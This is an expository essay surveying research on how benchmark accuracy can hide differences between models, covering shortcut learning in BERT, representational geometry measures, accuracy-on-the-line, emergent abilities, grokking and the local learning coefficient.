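On MNLI, any two copies chose the same label for 93.1% of examples on average, and all 100 copies labelled the same two-thirds of the set correctly. Yet when the subject and object were swapped, some copies were wrong every time, while the best was right two times in three. Every copy failed on the passive sentences, so that failure looks more like the ink marks than like underspecification. Across all the word-overlap items on which the shortcut fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copy did little better than guessing.

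The copies also differed measurably in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who tested whether a path through weight space could connect two copies while avoiding settings that perform badly. Grouping the copies by these connections gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their HANS scores on word-overlap items. The copies that used the shortcut and the ones that relied more on sentence structure were in separate basins, or low-error regions of weight space. Finding out which basin is better still requires a stress test.

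Keeping the copy with the best score wouldn't have helped much, because small differences between runs can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The runs' error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another. For the large version of BERT, however, the second figure was 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were worse than others.

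Shortcuts remain common in models much newer than BERT. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists documented shortcuts that include image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical cues, and notes that average accuracy can be high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on varying proportions of images with misleading cues. As the proportion rose, both models got better at kinds of misleading image they hadn't trained on, but worse at ordinary images. This suggests that shortcuts had contributed to their scores on ordinary images.

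### Two networks that draw the same skull

The copies of BERT behaved differently when tested on the right questions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that can't be told apart this way. Both draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the center) and returns a color, and running it on every pixel produces the picture. The picture therefore contains the network's output for every input in the frame, so two networks that draw the same picture behave the same on all those inputs.

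The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and added neurons over many generations, with no target picture. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the result as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They trained the second network to reproduce the finished skull picture. For this they used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in deep learning, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

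Because the inputs are pixel positions, each neuron's activations also form a picture, so we can see how each network builds up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, neurons tend to correspond to sensible parts or regularities, such as symmetry, which later neurons reuse. The trained network builds the same skull from disorderly pieces. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They call the ideal opposite a *unified factored representation*, and compare the two to spaghetti code and well-organized software. Both can pass the same tests, but well-organized software is easier to change. They also found that changing individual weights was much better at varying the underlying concepts in the more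 unified networks.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured representations in large models too, and that these may harm generalization, creativity and further learning. The skull example shows that identical behavior doesn't imply similar organization, but not how often large models are fractured. The two networks differ in more than the training algorithm, since one grew in stages without a fixed goal while the other had a fixed architecture and a single picture to match. A language model also learns from an enormous variety of text, which may reward reusing a mechanism when matching one picture doesn't. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain and that other uses of gradient descent might produce much less fracturing.

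### Counting the dimensions in use

Nobody can look at every neuron of a language model as a picture, so researchers summarize its activations with a few numbers. One approach is to ask how many dimensions the activations occupy. The activations of a layer with 4,000 neurons are a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and many inputs give a cloud of points. The cloud may spread out in all directions or lie close to a flat sheet. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, are the variances of the cloud along *K* perpendicular directions. Two common measures turn them into a number of dimensions:

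$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Both measures are 4 if the four eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero. For eigenvalues of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 12²/(81 + 3), or 1.71. The shares $p_i$ are 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083, which gives an effective rank of 2.31. The participation ratio is lower because squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest one more influence.

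Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, propose reporting such measures next to benchmark scores. They divide both by *K*, so the example would become 0.43 and 0.58. They also add the entropy floor, a measure based on output probabilities. It is the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that a model reaches as it reads more of a prompt. They used 100 unlabeled prompts to compute all three measures for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen 3B and Mistral 7B had similar accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen's activations occupied a much smaller share of the available dimensions.

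It is less clear what such a difference means. Of the nine correlations between the three measures and three benchmarks, only the one between entropy and BIG-Bench Hard was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and that was without adjusting for the nine tests. The measures may still be related to accuracy. Seven of the correlations were strong, between −0.65 and −0.75, but with eight models a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant.

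Chakraborty and colleagues also wrote two tests. Models with a lower entropy floor resolved ambiguous sentences better, and models with a lower participation ratio were better at continuing patterns of symbols (both correlations were −0.79). The first correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 when the models read other amounts of text before the measurement. Model size could also explain it, since larger models had lower entropy floors. On TruthfulQA, which the researchers hadn't designed, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy, but this fell to −0.29 and was no longer significant once they controlled for size. The profiles describe differences between models, but eight models are too few to tell whether those differences predict anything that size and accuracy don't.

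### Geometry and transfer to new classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of geometry on many more networks. They asked whether geometric measurements on familiar images could predict how useful a network's activations would be for recognizing classes of object it had never seen.

They take the activations in the layer just before the output and treat each class as its own cloud of points, or *manifold*. The network's last step is to separate these clouds with flat boundaries. To measure how easy this is, imagine projecting the clouds onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension, $N_\text{crit}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still has at least an even chance of separating them. Well-separated clouds survive severe projection,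 so their critical dimension is low. The theory breaks it down as

$$N_\text{crit} = \frac{P \cdot D_\text{eff}}{\Psi_\text{eff}\left(1 + R_\text{eff}^{-2}\right)}$$

where *P* is the number of clouds. The effective dimension, $D_\text{eff}$, is the number of dimensions in which a cloud varies, giving more weight to the points that matter for placing the boundary. The effective radius, $R_\text{eff}$, is the cloud's spread relative to the position of its center. The effective utility, $\Psi_\text{eff}$, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network squeezes its clouds more than separating them requires. Two clouds with an effective dimension of 9, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9 have a critical dimension of 10. Doubling the effective dimension doubles it to 20.

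A lower effective dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it was also associated with worse performance on new ones. Their explanation is that the network has overspecialized. It has discarded variation that didn't help with the training classes, and some of that variation would have helped with others. A higher effective dimension doesn't always mean better generalization, since untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalize poorly. The researchers apply their explanation only to networks that have already learned their task well.

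The first evidence comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each architecture and each of two training algorithms, the researchers tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks scored over 99% on their training images and between 88% and 95% on new images of the same classes. They then froze each network and trained a probe on its activations to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100, which don't overlap with the original ten. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated weakly and inconsistently with the probe's accuracy. Effective dimension, effective utility and the ordinary participation ratio predicted the probe's accuracy well across architectures, and the pattern held when ImageNet images replaced CIFAR-100.

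Chou and colleagues next studied image classifiers that people download from PyTorch, a widely used software library. PyTorch offers many classifiers with two sets of weights, and the newer set scores higher on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. The team measured both sets for 20 architectures. They predicted that one set would do better on new tasks if it had clearly higher effective dimension and utility, and otherwise made no prediction. They then trained probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

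The geometric rule made a prediction for 14 architectures and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report that choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure corresponds to 67 of 180, so it probably covers all 20 architectures. The published results imply that choosing by accuracy was right in about a third of those 126 comparisons, so comparing 73% with 37% does not overstate the geometric rule's advantage.

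The result looks less impressive against a baseline of always picking the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule picked the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Its whole advantage over the baseline comes from the remaining one, a Wide ResNet, for which it correctly picked the newer weights on eight of the nine datasets. In the rule's favor, it made no prediction for six other architectures, where the older and newer weights seem to have been about evenly matched. But it was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons for vision transformers. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to a single family, RegNet, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent.

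Several simpler measures did about as well. Chou and colleagues tested measures such as the participation ratio and the average distance between points in a class, alone and in pairs, and these were right between 62% and 76% of the time. The evidence therefore supports geometric measurement in general more than this particular formula. The better weights also lost most of their advantage when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network instead of only training a probe.

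Chakraborty and colleagues had found that a *lower* participation ratio was associated with better results. The two studies measured different things. One pooled all the tokens from general prompts to a language model, and the other measured each class of image separately. Still, a high or low number of dimensions shouldn't be treated as good in itself.

### Accuracy on the line

A model's accuracy on a test often predicts very well what it will do outside that test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on familiar data and on data that differed in some systematic way. Models usually did worse on the unfamiliar data, but by a predictable amount. When the two accuracies were rescaled and plotted against each other, the models fell along a straight line.

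| Trained on | Tested on | Share of variation the line explains (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set of images built the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new set of images built the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |

Training a model for longer, using more data from the same source, or changing the model's size only moved it along the line.

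Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which such a line must appear. Suppose examples of two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds in *d* dimensions, centered at **μ** and −**μ**, with standard deviation σ. A classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the origin, whose direction is a vector **θ** of length 1. Its accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\boldsymbol\theta \cdot \boldsymbol\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

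where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new data, the center moves to α**μ** + β**Δ**, where **Δ** is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The new accuracy is

$$\text{acc}' = \Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\boldsymbol\theta \cdot \boldsymbol\mu + \beta\,\boldsymbol\theta \cdot \boldsymbol\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right)$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so **θ** · **Δ** is close to zero, typically about 1/√*d*. Dropping that term leaves

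$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

This relation is a straight line when we apply Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old data gets about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

The derivation relies on the assumption that the change in the data is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Shortcuts violate that assumption. When cows appear on a beach, the data change in exactly the way that separates a model that uses the ground from one that uses the animal.

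Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the unfamiliar images come from a hospital not included in the training set. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, with an *R*² of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, *R*² rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

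Later studies found cases where the line slopes downward. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The trend disappeared when the researchers put all ten networks on one graph and kept only the versions with ten passes. They argue that earlier researchers missed such trade-offs because of the models they chose to compare. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse trends to some degree. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation.

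A positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar (in-distribution) and unfamiliar data can also hide a negative one within part of the unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the unfamiliar test data for examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the full set, but −0.60 over a subset with 77% of the images. Both are possible because a correlation doesn't measure how much one accuracy changes with the other. If ten extra points of accuracy on familiar data come with a loss of one point on 77% of the unfamiliar images and a gain of 20 points on the other 23%, accuracy on the full set still rises by about four points.

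Searching for a negative correlation makes finding one more likely, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The subset with the negative correlation ranged from three-quarters of the X-rays to about 6% of a set of sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an early version of the abstract that the line is "often" an artifact of pooling different examples. They changed this to "can be" in the published version, which fits this range better.

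### Close scores, or different reasons for them?

These findings might be compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while the copies of BERT were almost tied. Suppose accuracy on new data equals accuracy on familiar data minus a constant, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' familiar accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, *R*² is 15²/(15² + 2²), or 0.98. If the standard deviation is half a point, *R*² is 0.06, so familiar accuracy hardly predicts accuracy on new data, even though the relationship between them is the same. Similarly, accuracy and the stricter measure of correctness under rewording gave the same ranking for most pairs of models, but often gave different rankings for close ones.

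This explains only part of the disagreement, because the scatter differs so much from case to case. On the CIFAR-10 reproductions it is tiny, so models that tie on the old images also nearly tie on the new ones. Nearly tied copies of BERT, however, were up to 66 points apart on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. The size of that gap depends on whether the new data break a shortcut that some of the models use.

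Chou and colleagues' own results support this. When they tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the original ten classes, accuracy on clean images was the best, though imperfect, predictor. Geometry was a better predictor only when the classes were new. The spread of accuracies in the sweep was the same in both cases, so the closeness of the accuracies can't explain the difference. Miller and colleagues' tests also kept the original classes, while the transfer tests used new classes and required a new probe. Some of the apparent conflict comes from using "out-of-distribution" for both kinds of test.

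It also matters where a higher score comes from. Chou and colleagues published figures that allow a direct comparison for RegNet-Y, a family of image classifiers in several sizes. The last three columns give a probe's accuracy on new classes.

| Size and weights | ImageNet accuracy | Effective dimension | Food | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400MF, older | 74.1% | 10.98 | 68.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
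| 800MF, older | 76.4% | 11.27 | 72.3% | 52.9% | 42.3% |
| 800MF, newer | 78.8% | 9.42 | 68.0% | 43.4% | 30.1% |
| 16GF, older | 80.4% | 9.87 | 76.7% | 54.6% | 41.6% |

Going from the 400MF network to the larger 800MF network, both with older weights, adds 2.4 points of ImageNet accuracy and improves the results on all nine new datasets. Going from the older to the newer weights of the 800MF network, which were trained with a different recipe, also adds 2.4 points, but the results get worse on eight of the nine.

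The geometric measure can also fail, as the table shows. The 16GF network with older weights has a lower effective dimension and effective utility than the 400MF network, yet it does better on all nine datasets. Chou and colleagues used their rule only to choose between two sets of weights for one architecture, and the RegNet figures suggest that it shouldn't be used much more widely. Geometry was the better guide when comparing different training recipes for the same network, but accuracy was better when the networks differed in size and shared a recipe.

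Whether this division holds for language models is unknown, and one early result favors the ordinary score. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested whether geometric measures or in-distribution loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token, better predicted how well models would do on unfamiliar text, in this case computer code. The effective rank of the last layer's activations had a rank correlation of 0.83 with loss on code. This correlation nearly disappeared in three of four analyses that controlled for other predictors, but remained at 0.80 in the fourth. The study concludes that in-distribution loss predicts performance on unfamiliar text better than geometry does.

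## Can a model change inside while its accuracy stands still?

Accuracy can also hide changes in a single model as it trains. Suppose a model early in training gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.01. Later it gives that answer 0.45, but a wrong answer still has 0.50. The model picks a wrong answer and scores zero both times, although the right answer has become 45 times as likely. After a little more training, the right answer becomes the most likely one and the score jumps to 1. If this happens on many test questions at about the same time, accuracy stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

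Accuracy also distorts gradual progress when every token of a multi-token answer must be right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

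Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 eliminates three errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 eliminates less than one error and adds 56 points. Early progress is also easy to miss because tests are short. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

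### Emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about how abilities appear as language models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model's average loss usually falls smoothly as the model gets larger, but an all-or-nothing score can make that improvement look sudden.

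They tested this on models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers added more test questions, they found that even the smaller models' accuracy was above chance.

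Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those metrics. The researchers found stronger evidence by rescoring multiple-choice answers from Google's LaMDA models. When they used the squared error of the models' probabilities, the jumps in ability disappeared. They could also create jumps by changing the metric. Their image networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error as the networks grew, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures below a fixed error.

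Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities. An all-or-nothing score can also be appropriate. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from an answer with nine of its ten digits right, so for that person the model's usefulness really does jump when it starts getting every digit right.

Whether something changes suddenly inside the model is a separate question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, accept that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but they also cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics and internal representations during single training runs. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a finding that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, whether or not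 the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as evidence of a genuine reorganization. But those measures describe the model's text output, so the internal reorganization is an inference.

Gradual changes inside a model can also produce a sudden change in its behavior. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues on attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier tokens. Many heads developed gradually, but together they produced a sharp improvement in performance. An accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of whether the change inside a model was gradual or sudden.

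### Grokking

In the GPT-3 example, a finer score for the same outputs was enough to reveal the progress. Grokking is a harder case. A network that groks gets every training example right early on, but does badly on new examples for a long time before abruptly improving. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around at 113 like hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs approached 100% only after about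 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into angles, one for each of five frequencies, and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles for *a* and *b*. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

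where the α's are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. One frequency would hardly be enough, because an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 at frequency 14. But it gets −0.99 at frequency 35, so the waves together favor the right answer. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depended on these frequencies by deleting parts of its output scores. Deleting any of the five raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

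Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for its beginnings in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the network gets better at adding by rotation. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

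| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, training and test loss hardly moved while the network built a general method for adding. Test results improved only when the network lost its memorized solution, which had been interfering with its answers on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Test loss is continuous and it was flat too, so replacing accuracy with a smoother score wouldn't have revealed the change.

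Restricted and excluded loss couldn't have warned of the jump in that run, because Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the finished network to know which frequencies to track. The measures apply only to this kind of task, and the researchers couldn't predict when a jump would come. Grokking also depends on the training setup. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

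*Less is More* (2025) measured how many dimensions a network's activations occupy locally, which doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm. Computed on the training data alone, this number typically rose in the first few thousand steps of training on modular addition, then dropped markedly in the runs that grokked.

A sudden improvement in test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a general mechanism has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports "fake grokking", in which transformers that reuse the same weights across layers improved suddenly without forming the expected circuit. Findings from a single training run can also be misleading. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three that did not replicate with different random seeds, including the apparent discovery that training on a GPU suppresses grokking.

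It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which train on far more data and usually repeat each example far fewer times. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that quantitative results from grokking carry over, but they describe two similar cases in language models. Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns matching sentence structure formed before a model improved on a grammar benchmark, and Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau.

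### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers want a measure of internal change that works without knowing what the model is learning. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which describes how much freedom a model's weights have to vary without raising the loss much. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case

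$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full definition allows an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose two models each have a single weight, *w*, and one has loss *w*² while the other has loss *w*⁴. Both have a minimum loss of 0 at *w* = 0, so the loss at that point doesn't distinguish them. But *w*² is below ε when *w* is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), while *w*⁴ is below ε when *w* is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). If ε is 0.0001, these intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the coefficients. The flatter minimum has the lower coefficient, and mathematicians call it more degenerate.

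A model with *d* weights and a loss that curves upward like *w*² in every direction has a coefficient of *d*/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to it. The coefficient therefore measures effective complexity, and a network with millions of weights can have one much lower than *d*/2.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the coefficient to change when a model reorganizes. In Bayesian statistics, the weights near a solution become more probable as a quantity called free energy falls. With *n* training examples and average loss *L*, free energy is approximately

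$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 40 but a loss 0.01 lower. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until there are about 31,000 examples, after which the more complex one does. This is only an analogy for what happens as a network trains, because ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained weights *w*\* and checking how much worse they perform:

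$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the training data. The sampling uses a noisy version of gradient descent and picks weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term makes low-loss weights more likely, and the second keeps the samples close to *w*\*. Without the second term, the average loss is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴, so the estimator gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

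The second term can distort the result. For a loss of *aw*², the true coefficient is 1/2 however small *a* is, as long as it is positive. The estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a + \gamma}$$

If γ equals 2*n*βa, the estimate is 1/4, the true value for *w*⁴. If *a* is tiny, the estimate is close to zero. Estimates made with the same settings can still help compare stages of training, but their absolute values should be read with caution.

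### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the estimate briefly leveled off, and then used other measurements to find out what had changed in each stage.

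In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. In the second, it learned longer common phrases. In the third, some attention heads began to look back at the previous token, and in the fourth, others became induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". As these heads formed, the model got better at using earlier context. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the researchers didn't determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage.

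Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. In a second model, which learned linear regression from examples in its input, the coefficient showed clear boundaries between stages that standard measures of curvature didn't. These results are good evidence that the coefficient responds to real developments, but weaker evidence that it finds changes that don't show in the outputs, because most of the stages also changed the model's behavior. The coefficient's main advantage is that researchers don't have to guess which ability to test.

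Lau and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced networks with lower coefficients, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. The networks with lower coefficients had higher test accuracy, so test accuracy also showed differences that training loss didn't.

### Where the coefficient falls short

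Barez and colleagues point out that the evidence for the coefficient is mostly retrospective. Researchers detect a transition after training and match it to a known event, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy could explain how long a network takes to grok. He trained 500 small networks on modular addition, and 168 of them grokked. The change in free energy was related to the time to grok in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. He estimated coefficients only for the networks that grokked, so the experiment can't show whether the coefficient distinguishes them from the networks that didn't.

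He repeated the test on toy models of superposition, which are tiny networks that represent many features in a few dimensions and often reorganize abruptly as they train. In these models, the direction of the relation depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

The estimated coefficient can also change when no circuit is forming. In an informal experiment with toy models of superposition, it drifted about three times as much in a setting without any such transition as in the standard one. Only about a quarter of the 20 runs in the standard setting made a clean jump. The estimate was higher at those jumps than at random points in the same runs, so it carried some information, but a change in it wasn't enough to show that a circuit had formed.

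Some of the trouble comes from the estimator. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of increasing degree *d* and got estimates below the coefficient of *d*/2 he expected. A likely reason is that some terms barely affect the loss. If inputs are no larger than 0.5, for example, their hundredth power is below 10⁻³⁰, so that term adds almost nothing to the estimate. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can produce the same polynomial function when inputs come from a limited interval, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval must have the same coefficients.

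The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply the estimator throughout training, when the network usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates only with a large enough γ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) adds that the sampling can take many epochs to settle. It proposes a related measure that uses KL divergence to track how far the outputs change. This measure needs fewer samples and works away from a minimum.

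### An internal signal at an accuracy of 0.025

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for internal progress in a network that was still failing its test. The 30-million-parameter network is a recurrent-depth model, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly before answering. Its questions are about an invented world of entities and relations. A two-hop question follows two relations in a row, as in "Who is the teacher of Anna's brother?", and a three-hop question follows three. There are 40 possible answers, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.025.

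Lam-Muir trained one copy on questions written in arbitrary symbols and another on questions in English-like sentences. Once a copy scored above 95% on new questions, it moved on to longer ones. The symbolic copy needed 70 epochs to learn three-hop questions, and the verbal copy needed 13,055. During that stage, the verbal copy never answered more than three of 40 four-hop test questions correctly, and it ended the stage with none correct. It then mastered four-hop questions in eight more epochs.

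During those 13,055 epochs, the verbal copy may have built something that it could reuse for longer questions. The test results fit other explanations too, so Lam-Muir doesn't draw that conclusion.

The internal measurements give limited evidence that the model progressed before it succeeded. At one point in training, a signal meant to reflect the content of a question reached 93.25, while accuracy on new two-hop questions was 0.025, no better than guessing. A control for merely parsing the question gave 88.5, and Lam-Muir had set a bound of 89.5 in advance to rule out other explanations. The signal passed that bound by a modest margin, and this single observation doesn't establish when the model acquired any particular mechanism.

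Lam-Muir also trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's activations, using only questions that the model hadn't yet answered correctly.

| Questions | Probe on trained model | Probe on untrained model | Guessing from answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Symbolic | 10.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The symbolic result is fairly convincing, since none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data did as well. The verbal result is much weaker. It beat all but 12 of its reshufflings but was only 0.8 points above what answer frequencies alone would give. In both cases the probe was usually wrong, and it found nothing for many of the possible answers. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds.

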